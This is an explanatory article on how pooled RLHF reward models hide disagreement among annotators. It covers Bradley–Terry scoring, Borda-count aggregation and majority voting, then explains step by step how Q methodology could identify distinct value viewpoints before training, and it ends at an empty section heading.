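# Finding distinct value viewpoints in human feedback data before training on it

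## What an averaged preference label leaves out

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and developers then adjust it to answer questions in ways people like. Much of this adjustment relies on human judgments, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

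The people who judge answers, called annotators, often disagree about which answer is better, and the usual method merges their choices into one score. If annotators hold a few distinct and coherent views of what makes an answer good, merging hides those views. Some machine learning methods look for them before training by grouping annotators according to the labels they gave. Q methodology, an older method from social science, looks for them by asking people to rank a fixed set of statements.

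### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-step recipe, as used for InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons, each of which is one annotator's choice of the better of two responses. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Third, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained in the first step.

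RLHF is now only part of this later training. The RLHF Book describes it alongside training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and explains that RLHF covers style and preferences that are hard to quantify. People are most likely to disagree about these.

The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If $r(x, A)$ is the score of response A to prompt $x$, the formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

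$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula has no term for the annotator. A pooled reward model, fitted to all the labels as if they came from one person, therefore treats annotators as interchangeable, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. It treats two people who disagree as two noisy readings of the same underlying quality. This is reasonable when people share a standard and sometimes make mistakes, but wrong when their standards differ. In that case the pooled model also generally has the wrong mathematical form, since *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous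 Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several.

### Two populations with one score

Two populations of annotators compare responses A and B. In population 1, each person picks A 58% of the time. In population 2, 60% of people pick A 90% of the time, and the other 40% pick it 10% of the time. A's overall share in population 2 is also 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so a pooled reward model gives A the same lead in both cases, ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. That lead doesn't show that people in population 1 have only a weak preference, while population 2 contains two groups with strong and opposite preferences.

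The pooled lead differs from the average preference in population 2. Fitting the formula to each camp separately gives A a lead of ln 9 = 2.20 in the larger camp and a deficit of 2.20 in the smaller one. The average of these, weighted by camp size, is a lead of 0.44. Averaging choices gives a different answer from averaging preferences because the formula's S-shaped curve compresses strong preferences.

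The two populations do differ, and a developer could detect the difference by recording which annotator gave each label. If each person judged the pair twice, independently, members of population 1 would repeat their choice 51% of the time, and members of population 2 would do so 82% of the time. The developer cannot detect this difference from one anonymous label per person, however many people give one, so whether viewpoints can be identified at all depends on what the developer recorded.

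Developers have often recorded little about how annotators disagree. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided the comparisons among its contractors but, to save money, collected only one person's label for most of them. Ouyang and colleagues reported that contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which could reflect occasional mistakes by everyone or a minority that consistently disagrees. They warned that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) observe in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or release one merged label. According to Lambert in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone also reduces graded judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

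Annotators often disagree in datasets that keep their individual labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained individual labels for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. After they set aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed on the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then tested whether the size of the gap between a reward model's scores could distinguish these pairs from the ones annotators agreed on. Bradley–Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label made almost no difference, since the models still gave each response a single number.

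This is good evidence that pooling hides disagreement, but weaker evidence that the disagreement is about values. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of pairs that annotators disagreed on by hand and found that the most common cause was length (38% in MultiPref, 44% in HelpSteer2). Prompts with more than one sensible reading accounted for about a fifth.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

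With three or more responses, a pooled model also has to rank them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. Their term "hidden context" covers anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied.

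The Borda count is a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate, and the candidate with the most points wins. For reward models, a response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, a response's predicted average win rate must equal its average win rate in the data, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must fall in the same order as the observed win rates, which are the Borda counts.

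*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The Borda count, which picks the option with the most wins, chooses red, although three of the five people like blue best.

The Borda rule favors broadly acceptable answers, sometimes over answers that people actually want. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. One strongly favors long summaries, one strongly favors short ones, and one slightly favors medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but rank first, because they win about 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. Even this small margin can matter, because the reinforcement-learning step can turn a small gap in score into a large shift in what the model writes.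 Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a reward model, follows the same Borda order.

The rule can also override a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot that learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to leave this information out, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need it.

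Their experiment on real data used two labeling criteria instead of two kinds of people. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 3.7% of these prompts, and one trained on the helpfulness half did so on 52.4%. A model trained on both halves did so on 25.1%, a compromise between the two criteria that no annotator had been asked to make.

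Pooling does not always go wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the pooled order matches the order of average utility. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argue that RLHF with capped rewards serves average utility reasonably well. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that RLHF respects pairwise majorities under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), one of those assumptions is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. Much real data is labeled this way, but a pair with only one label contains no record of disagreement.

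The Borda theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that each response's score can be set independently, but a real reward model is a network whose scores all depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this restriction, a reward model can rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse.

### Majority votes and averages

Some developers collect several labels per comparison and keep only the majority's choice. This discards the margin, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split become the same label. In the 58% example, if three random people label the pair and only their majority choice enters the data, A's share rises from 58% to about 62%. With 101 people it would be about 95%, making a weak or contested preference look like consensus.

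Averaging preference labels keeps the margin but discards who was on each side and whether they were consistent. Taking a majority vote before fitting produces what voting theorists call the Copeland rule, which counts the head-to-head contests each option wins. In the color example, blue beats red and green 3–2 each, so it wins under Copeland even though two people rank it last. Red wins under Borda because nobody ranks it last.

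Majority voting is still useful when people are trying to apply the same standard but make mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label among three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But majority voting and averaging both remove the information needed to distinguish a mistake from a minority view.

### Viewpoints, clusters, groups and dimensions

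A viewpoint is a coherent pattern of priorities that several people share. For example, someone might want a medical answer to state risks bluntly, say where the evidence is weak, and leave the decision to the patient, all for the same reason. This coherence makes it possible to predict that person's choices on prompts they have not yet judged.

A cluster is a computed group of annotators whose labels resemble one another's more than they resemble other people's. A shared viewpoint can produce a cluster, but so can a shared habit, such as always picking the longer answer, or different instructions given to one batch of workers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) usefully sorts the causes into the data (an ambiguous text), the task (its wording or interface) and the annotators. Only causes in the annotators could reflect a viewpoint, and only if they are systematic and common to several people.

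Demographic groups are defined before labeling starts, by recorded attributes like age or country. They matter for labeling. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, cites evidence that annotators flag hate speech more readily when it targets their own racial identity. It also criticizes the coarse categories that datasets use for identity. Two women of the same age and country can want opposite things from a chatbot, and people in every demographic category can share a viewpoint, so splitting the labels by demographics can't replace looking for viewpoints in the labels themselves.

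The last possibility is that people differ by degree. Preference for long answers probably varies this way, with most people somewhere in the middle and no gaps along the scale. An algorithm required to return three clusters will still divide the scale into three slices. The slices may predict labels fairly well, but they are not distinct viewpoints, and a single adjustable setting for length would describe the same people better. Much theoretical work, including that of Shirali and colleagues, starts from a fixed set of user types and so assumes that people fall into distinct groups.

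### The order of work

These confusions suggest a sequence, in which each step can stop the next:

1. Find candidate viewpoints, by asking a small and varied set of people what they want from answers and why. Q methodology suits this step. It supplies hypotheses that do not come from the quirks of one set of labels.
2. Check the feedback data. The labels need annotator identities, several judgments per person and enough items that different people have both judged. The answers also need to be stable enough to reflect an opinion.
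3. Cluster the annotators by their labels.
4. Test the clusters against data that played no part in forming them, and against what the same algorithm returns when there are no groups to find.
5. Train reward models that score responses separately for each cluster that survives.
6. Decide how much each viewpoint should count in the final model. No statistic settles this, and whoever fits a pooled reward model has already settled it in favor of the Borda count.

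A team that stops at the second or fourth step may still learn that it needs new labels, or that the differences among its annotators are mainly noise and matters of degree. In the second case, a pooled model loses much less information.

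## How a Q study finds shared viewpoints

In a Q methodology study, each participant ranks the same set of statements, and the researcher looks for people with similar rankings. The British psychologist William Stephenson proposed the idea in *Technique of Factor Analysis* (1935), a letter to *Nature*.

Psychologists already used factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few underlying patterns. They would correlate people's scores on several tests, for instance to learn whether people who do well at arithmetic also do well at vocabulary. Stephenson's method instead correlates the people, based on how they score essays, pictures or other material. Applied to ratings of chatbot answers, it would find raters with similar priorities, while the usual analysis would find answers that attract similar ratings.

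The swap works only if all of one person's scores share a unit. According to *An Historical Note*, this requirement worried Godfrey Thomson, the psychologist who first used the letter q for correlations between persons. An IQ of 110, for example, can't be compared with a reading grade of 8. Stephenson avoided the problem by having participants compare the items with one another, so every score is on a single scale, such as agreement.

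### Collecting and choosing the statements

A study begins with a large pool of things people say about the topic, which Q researchers call the concourse. According to *A Primer on Q Methodology* (Brown, 1993), interviews are the most common source, but newspapers, talk shows and essays also work. The statements should be opinions, because when people disagree about a fact, some of them may simply be misinformed.

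The researcher then cuts the pool down to a set that one person can sort, usually 40 to 80 statements according to Zabala's *qmethod*, a paper that introduces software for the analysis. Brown keeps the set balanced by dividing the pool into categories and taking an equal number of statements from each. For example, two types of statement crossed with three schools of thought make six categories, and eight statements from each make a set of 48. The categories are used only to avoid gaps in the set, and the later analysis ignores them because participants may read a statement quite differently from the researcher.

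A team can also reuse an existing set of statements. For *Software Engineering Research Community Viewpoints on Rapid Reviews* (2019), Cartaxo, Pinto and colleagues adapted 50 statements from a medical study to learn what software researchers think of rapid reviews. These reviews summarize the evidence on a question faster and less thoroughly than full reviews do.

### Choosing people for variety

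Participants in a Q study need to be varied, but they do not need to be numerous or representative, because the study is meant to identify which viewpoints exist, not how many people hold each one. Brown notes that even Q studies of public opinion rarely use more than 50 people.

This makes a study easier to run, but it can't find a viewpoint that none of its participants hold. Cartaxo and colleagues reached 1,113 researchers by email, and 37 took part in a task advertised as taking 45 minutes. Of those 37, 59% were in South America and 32% in Europe. The study is decent evidence for the four viewpoints it found, but poor evidence that they are the only ones.

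For annotator pools in general, Xu and colleagues recommend using several recruitment channels and setting quotas for different parts of the population. A Q study can use both to recruit a wider range of participants, without matching the population's proportions. Quotas will miss viewpoints unrelated to demographics, so a developer could also invite annotators who often disagreed with the majority on earlier labels.

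### Sorting the cards

Each participant receives the statements on cards, with an instruction about what to rank them by. Paid annotators are used to applying a client's rules, so researchers have to ask for their own view. An instruction from the Community Alignment dataset, a collection of preference labels described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), would suit a Q study well: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value."

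Participants usually start by sorting the statement cards into three piles, for agreement, disagreement and everything else. They then place the cards in columns of fixed sizes, with fewer places at the ends than in the middle. Cartaxo and colleagues used seven columns, from −3 to +3. The column number becomes the statement's score, and the finished ranking is the person's Q sort.

SJSU iSchool's *Q Methodology* (2026) describes participants sorting quickly until they reach two statements that they like equally but can't place equally high. Ratings would let them avoid this choice. An annotator who gives honesty, brevity and warmth five stars each hasn't told the developer which to prioritize when they conflict.

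After the sort, the researcher asks participants to explain their placements. Brown recommends an interview that starts with the statements at the two ends, and adds that the ones at zero can also be revealing. Cartaxo and colleagues asked for written explanations of the cards at −3 and +3. Explanations matter because a placement alone can mislead. One participant in their most skeptical group strongly rejected the statement that rapid reviews are "quick and dirty", which looks like enthusiasm, but commented only that such reviews can be valuable in some contexts.

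### An invented example with four annotators

In this invented example, four annotators, Ana, Ben, Chi and Dev, rank nine statements about how an assistant should answer practical questions. The grid has one place at +2, two at +1, three at 0, two at −1 and one at −2. A real study would need many more statements and people.

| | The assistant should... | Ana | Ben | Chi | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
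| 1 | warn about risks the user didn't mention | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | say how sure it is | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | link to its sources | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | keep the answer short | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | put the conclusion first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | open with a friendly remark | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 7 | recommend one option instead of listing several | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | use humor where it fits | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
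| 9 | guess what an unclear question means instead of asking | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Statement 7 has an average score of zero, but only because the annotators split two against two.

The analysis starts by correlating every pair of people. If $x_{jp}$ is the score that person $p$ gave statement $j$, and $\bar{x}_p$ is that person's average score, the correlation between $p$ and $q$ is

$$r_{pq} = \frac{\sum_j (x_{jp}-\bar{x}_p)(x_{jq}-\bar{x}_q)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (x_{jp}-\bar{x}_p)^2 \; \sum_j (x_{jq}-\bar{x}_q)^2}}$$

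Everyone fills the same columns, so every sort has an average of 0 and the same sum of squares, here 12. To find the correlation between two people, we can therefore multiply their scores for each statement, add up the products and divide by 12. For Ana and Ben the products add up to 10, so their correlation is 10/12 = 0.83. For Chi and Dev it is 9/12 = 0.75. The four correlations between a member of one pair and a member of the other lie between −0.17 and 0.

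Brown does the same calculation with differences. Ana and Ben are one column apart on four statements, so their squared differences add up to 4. Dividing 4 by the two sums of squares added together (24) and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.83 again.

The correlations across the pairs are near zero, not near −1. Ana and Chi disagree on statement 7, but their overall priorities are unrelated rather than opposed. An assistant could satisfy both of them on most points, for instance with a short answer that includes a warning.

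Brown also gives a rough standard error for a correlation, $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ statements, and treats correlations as substantial once they exceed 2 to 2.5 standard errors. With nine statements, the threshold is 0.67 to 0.83, so the correlation between Chi and Dev would be borderline. With 50 statements, the threshold falls to 0.28 to 0.35.

### Extracting and rotating factors

A factor is a pattern that several people's sorts approximate, and a person's loading is the correlation between their sort and that pattern. Most researchers extract factors using either principal components analysis or the centroid method, an older technique that gives similar results.

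Principal components analysis finds the weighted combination of sorts that accounts for the most variation among them. It then finds the best combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until no variation remains. The researcher decides how many components to keep. In the example, the researcher keeps the first two, which account for 48% and 42% of the variation.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Factor 1 (rotated) | Factor 2 (rotated) |
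|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Ben | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Chi | −0.59 | 0.73 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| Dev | −0.55 | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.93 |

Before rotation, component 1 contrasts Ana and Ben with Chi and Dev, while component 2 reflects what all four share. Both components describe the data correctly, but neither resembles the view of anyone in the example. Rotation fixes this by turning the axes. Each person's two loadings are coordinates, so each person is a point on a plane. Turning the axes by about 36° puts one axis close to Ana and Ben and the other close to Chi and Dev. The points stay where they are, and the two factors together still account for 90% of the variation.

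The most common method, varimax, automatically chooses the angle that makes the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible, so that people tend to load either strongly or hardly at all. Brown prefers that the researcher choose the angle using hunches and prior knowledge. In the primer's example, Brown turned the axes by about 70° to bring two people together because one had cited the other with approval.

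Rotating by judgment can reveal a pattern that varimax misses, but it also lets researchers find what they expected. A developer with a stake in the result would do better to commit to varimax in advance and report any other rotation next to it.

Loadings can also be strongly negative, which means the person ranked the statements in roughly the reverse of the factor's typical order. One of Brown's factors had five sorts at its positive end and three at its negative end. Brown treated the two ends as separate viewpoints and computed a typical ranking for each.

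### From defining sorts to a typical ranking

The next step is to choose each factor's defining sorts, the ones that load clearly on that factor only. Zabala gives the usual automatic rule. With $\ell_f$ for a person's loading on factor $f$ and $N$ for the number of statements, the sort defines factor $f$ if

$$\ell_f > \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell_f^2 > \sum_{g \neq f} \ell_g^2$$

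The first condition requires a loading that is unlikely to be due to chance. The cutoff is 0.65 for nine statements and 0.28 for 50. The second requires the person to be closer to this factor than to all the others combined. All four sorts in the example meet both conditions. In a study with 50 statements, someone who loaded 0.6 on both factors would meet the first condition but fail the second, because both squared loadings would be 0.36.

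Leaving out mixed sorts makes the factors more distinct, but the people who made those sorts still use the assistant. In the rapid-review study, 12, 8, 6 and 4 sorts defined the four factors, and the remaining 7 of the 37 defined none. A developer should report how many sorts define no factor, because the viewpoints describe the people who made them badly.

The defining sorts are then combined into one ranking, with more weight for people who are closer to the factor. For a loading of $f$, the weight is

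$$w = \frac{f}{1-f^2}$$

The weight rises steeply as the loading approaches 1. In Brown's illustration, a sort with a loading of 0.93 has a weight of 6.88, and one with a loading of 0.72 has a weight of 1.50, so the first counts more than four times as much. In the example, Ana and Ben have weights of 11.1 and 11.5 on factor 1, and Chi and Dev have weights of 7.5 and 7.3 on factor 2.

Each statement's weighted total is $T_j = \sum_i w_i x_{ji}$, where the sum runs over the factor's defining sorts. Factors have different numbers of defining sorts and different weights, so the totals need a common scale:

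$$z_j = \frac{T_j - \bar{T}}{s_T}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ and $s_T$ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals across all statements. For statement 7 on factor 1, the total is −11.1 − 11.5 = −22.6. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 25.0, so the z-score is −0.90. The statement's z-score on factor 2 is +0.93.

Finally, the researcher puts the statements back into the original grid in order of their z-scores. The result is the factor's typical ranking, which shows how an ideal representative of the viewpoint would have sorted the statements.

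| Statement | Factor 1: z-score | Factor 1: column | Factor 2: z-score | Factor 2: column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warn about risks | 1.35 | +1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2. Say how sure it is | 1.37 | +2 | −0.47 | −1 |
| 3. Link to sources | 0.90 | +1 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 4. Keep it short | 0.00 | 0 | 1.40 | +2 |
| 5. Conclusion first | 0.00 | 0 | 1.38 | +1 |
| 6. Friendly remark | 0.00 | 0 | −1.85 | −2 |
| 7. Recommend one option | −0.90 | −1 | 0.93 | +1 |
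| 8. Use humor | −1.37 | −2 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 9. Guess the meaning | −1.35 | −1 | −0.47 | −1 |

The columns for factor 1 are identical to Ben's sort, and those for factor 2 are identical to Chi's. This happens because each factor has only two defining sorts, so the sort with the slightly larger weight decides every near-tie. The z-scores of statements 1 and 2 are only 0.02 apart on factor 1, but the statements are in different columns. With so few defining sorts, the z-scores are a better guide than the columns.

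### Reading the factors

To interpret a factor, researchers look at the statements at its two ends, the statements on which it differs from other factors, and the reasons its defining participants gave. Zabala and Pascual (2016), in *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives*, set out the standard test for a difference. It starts with a factor's reliability, which depends only on the number of defining sorts, $p$:

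$$R = \frac{0.8\,p}{1 + 0.8\,(p-1)}$$

The 0.8 is a conventional guess at how well two sorts by the same person would correlate. The standard error of a factor's z-scores is $\sqrt{1-R}$, and the standard error of the difference between two factors is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A statement distinguishes two factors if its z-scores on them differ by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference.

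With two defining sorts per factor, the reliability is 0.89, each standard error is 0.33, and the z-scores have to differ by more than 0.92. Statements 1 to 7 meet this threshold, with a difference of 1.83 for statement 7. Statements 8 and 9 are just below it, at 0.91 and 0.88, so the standard analysis would classify them as consensus statements.

Zabala and Pascual point out that consensus statements can reflect common ground, but also ambiguous wording or a subject that people avoid taking a position on. In the example, Ben dislikes humor far more than Chi does, and a larger study might well find a real difference on humor.

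Factor 1 looks like the view of people who want to check an answer and make the decision themselves. They want warnings, sources and a statement of confidence, and they prefer several options to one recommendation. Factor 2 looks like the view of people who want a quick decision. They want a short answer that starts with the conclusion and has no small talk. These descriptions are guesses until Ana, Ben, Chi and Dev explain their choices. For example, Chi might want short answers because they are easier to read on a phone, which would reflect Chi's circumstances more than a value.

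Cartaxo and colleagues named their four groups unconvinced, enthusiastic, picky and pragmatic. A statement about needing more research before deciding how to feel about rapid reviews scored +1 in the unconvinced group's typical ranking and −1, 0 and −2 in the others. All four groups rejected the idea that spending more time on a review makes it more valid. Two researchers interpreted the first factor together, and then one interpreted the rest while another checked the work. A developer could also show each description to the people who defined the factor and ask what it gets wrong.

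### Principles or full responses

A developer running a Q study with annotators has to decide what to put on the cards. One option is principles for the assistant's behavior, like the nine in the example. The developer could draw these from its published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and from user complaints and comments annotators wrote while labeling. The published rules shouldn't be the only source, because they leave out whatever the developer didn't think of or chose not to allow. General theories of values are also a poor fit. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) built 140 moral statements from such theories, but moral priorities don't determine how long or cautious an answer should be.

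Principles make the factors easy to interpret, and one principle can apply to many prompts. Their main weakness is that people endorse the same principle without agreeing on what it requires. Almost everyone wants an assistant to be honest and helpful, so cards with those words would produce one large factor and hide the disagreements that matter for training. Statements that include a trade-off work better. For example, "Warn about risks even if the answer becomes much longer" makes participants weigh warnings against length. Even then, someone who ranks warnings highly may pick the answer without them when shown both.

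The other option is to put full responses to one prompt on the cards. For example, participants could sort 24 answers to a question about whether to stop taking a medicine. This is much closer to what annotators normally do. It also yields more information than single comparisons, since sorting nine responses into the example's grid orders 31 of the 36 possible pairs. Xu and colleagues warn that a choice between two responses hides much of the variety in people's preferences, even when the dataset records who made it.

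*Value Portrait* (2025) is a partial precedent, though it used ratings instead of Q sorts. Its researchers had GPT-4o write five distinct responses to each query, then correlated people's ratings of each response with their answers to questionnaires about values and personality. Only 836 of 7,800 correlations were significant. Most single responses therefore reveal little about any one value, which is a reason to interpret the whole pattern of a sort rather than one or two favorites.

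Responses are also harder to interpret because each one combines a length, a tone, a level of caution and a piece of advice. Two people can put the same response at the top for different reasons. To help separate those reasons, a team could use Brown's balanced design and write short and long answers, with and without warnings, giving either one recommendation or several options. That makes eight combinations, and three versions of each make 24 cards. If people on a factor consistently favor the short versions whatever else varies, the factor is at least partly about length.

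Reading the responses also takes time. Forty responses of 200 words come to 8,000 words, and participants have to remember them well enough to compare them. The factors found with one prompt may not apply to others, since people who want blunt medical advice may not want blunt comments on their poetry.

Principles are probably the better starting point, because they give the developer a hypothesis to test on many prompts. The same people could then sort responses to two or three very different prompts. If Ana and Ben still sort the responses similarly, their shared principles probably affect what they choose. If they don't, the developer learns that shared principles may not lead to shared choices before labeling thousands of comparisons.

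### Placing many more annotators

A full sort is too slow for thousands of annotators, and a few dozen varied participants can't show how common each viewpoint is. Zabala suggests using the results to develop a quick test for larger populations. The test could ask annotators which of two statements matters more to them, using pairs that the factors rank in opposite orders.

The example supplies three such pairs. People on factor 1 should choose statement 1 over 4, 2 over 7, and 3 over 5, and people on factor 2 should make the opposite choices. Three questions are too few, since someone answering at random would match one factor or the other on all three a quarter of the time. With ten pairs and a requirement of at least nine matches with one factor, random answers would qualify about 2% of the time. Anyone with fewer matches should not be assigned to a factor, because even the nearest one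 may describe them badly.

Pairs become awkward with three or more factors. Annotators could instead sort about a dozen distinguishing statements into a small grid, and the developer could correlate each sort with every factor's z-scores. With so few statements, the rule for defining sorts would require a correlation above 0.57, so the developer could place only people who resemble a factor quite closely.

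The short questionnaire needs its own test on new people who complete both it and the full sort. Testing it on the original participants would make it look too accurate, because the developer chose questions that separated those people. The questionnaire also can't reveal a viewpoint that the Q study missed. If it can't match a large group of people to any viewpoint, the study may have missed one, or those people may have answered carelessly. An open question about what the questionnaire left out would help distinguish these explanations.

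Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset made a median of 67 comparisons each, so ten short questions would increase the number of judgments by about 15% and the amount of reading by much less. If annotators answer the questions before they start labeling, the developer can store each annotator's scores with their identity and later check whether people on the same factor also choose the same responses.

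## What Q methodology assumes and how its results have held up

A Q analysis returns factors even if every participant sorts the cards at random, because principal components analysis finds the largest patterns in any data. Whether the factors describe real viewpoints depends on assumptions about the grid, the statements, the analysis and the participants. Q researchers have tested some of these assumptions, mostly in small studies from the 1970s to the early 1990s.

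### What the forced grid discards

Each column in a Q study holds a fixed number of statements, the same for every participant, so the finished sorts don't show how much a person agrees with the statements overall. Suppose one annotator agrees with all the statements and would rate them from 6 to 10 out of 10, while another disagrees with all of them and would rate them from 1 to 5. If both rank the statements in the same order, their Q sorts will be identical.

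Collecting ratings wouldn't change the factors, because the correlation formula subtracts each person's average and divides by their spread. But the ratings would preserve how people differ in average and spread. A Q study can recover some of this information by recording how many cards each participant first put in the agreement and disagreement piles.

Losing the average matters little when training a reward model on comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. Losing the spread matters more, because someone who would reject almost any answer without a warning can produce the same sort as someone who slightly prefers warnings. A factor can therefore suggest which responses a group prefers, but not how strongly.

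A forced grid can also push statements into columns whose labels don't fit them. Zheng and colleagues asked 35 people to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns. Most people would accept nearly all of the statements, such as that one shouldn't steal or that public spaces should be reasonably clean. But every participant had to put a total of 20 statements in the −3 and −4 columns, which the team defined as "clearly wrong" and "extremely unacceptable".

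The results look odd at the bottom of the scale. The team named its largest factor "Empathic Protection", but the factor's lowest column includes the statements that a society with widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally and that unequal pay for the same work is unjust. Participants may have used the column for whatever seemed least urgent, or they may have been reacting to the injustice instead of the claim about it. They wrote a reason for every card at either end, so their comments might show which explanation is right. A developer can avoid some of this confusion by labeling the ends "most important" and "least important".

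### Whether the statements cover the debate

A factor can only reflect differences that the statements let people express. Thomas and Baas (1992), in *The Issue of Generalization in Q Methodology*, tested for one possible gap in a set of statements. In their first study of opinions about Ronald Reagan, 75 people sorted 56 statements, half favorable and half critical. The analysis produced one factor for admirers, one for critics and a third that the researchers discarded as meaningless.

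They suspected they had missed a third view because the statements included no mixed opinions. For a second study, they added mixed and neutral statements, making 60 in all, and recruited 47 new people. They again found only admirers and critics, so the lack of such statements probably didn't cause the first result. But the two sets otherwise used the same categories, so they would have missed the same topics.

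Uneven coverage is a subtler problem. A correlation sums over all the statements, so a topic with more statements has more influence on which participants appear similar. Zheng and colleagues started from a theory with 19 basic values and had two experts check the coverage. Even so, 42 of the 140 statements concern a single value, justice and the welfare of all people. One statement concerns pleasure, and none has novelty, humility or control over resources as its main value. Two participants who agree about justice but want very different lives could look much alike. Similarly, a developer who writes ten statements about length and two about honesty will probably find factors about length.

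### What a significant loading means

A random sort would exceed the cutoff of $1.96/\sqrt{N}$, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time. A stricter version reduces this to 1%:

$$|\ell| > \frac{2.58}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This gives a cutoff of 0.43 for 36 statements and 0.22 for 140. With many statements, the rule admits people whom the factor barely describes. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a person's sort that the factor accounts for, which is 18% at a loading of 0.43 and 5% at 0.22.

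The cutoff also assumes that the factor is independent of each participant's sort, although that sort helped to create it. If five people sort at random, each person's sort will correlate with the average of all five at about $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$, which is twice the cutoff for 140 statements. With 22 people, the correlation falls to 0.21. Passing the cutoff is therefore weakest as evidence for small factors, which are also the most likely to represent a minority. A better test would compare each person's sort with a ranking computed only from the other members' sorts.

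### The researcher's choices

Rotation doesn't change how well the factors fit. If $L$ is the table of loadings and $R$ is any rotation, then

$$(LR)(LR)^{\top} = LL^{\top}$$

The two versions imply the same correlations between people, so those correlations can't show which one is right.

The Reagan studies illustrate the risk. Thomas and Baas used C. Fred Alford's theory that Reagan appealed to people by relieving their anxiety about problems they felt powerless to solve. They chose statements to fit the theory and rotated the factors by judgment, guided mainly by the theory, so the abundant support they reported for it in both studies is partly circular. In two later studies of George H. W. Bush, they had no such theory to guide the rotation and used varimax, an automatic method. They also tried rotating by judgment but couldn't improve on the varimax result. The Bush studies are therefore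 a better test of what the method finds when no theory guides the rotation.

Dieteren and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological choices in applications of Q methodology*, reviewed 613 articles from 2015 to 2019. Researchers' choices varied quite a lot, though mostly within limits. Many articles described these choices unclearly or not at all, so readers often can't tell how much discretion the researchers used. The review includes a reporting checklist, which a developer could fill in before collecting any sorts.

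### Viewpoints without percentages

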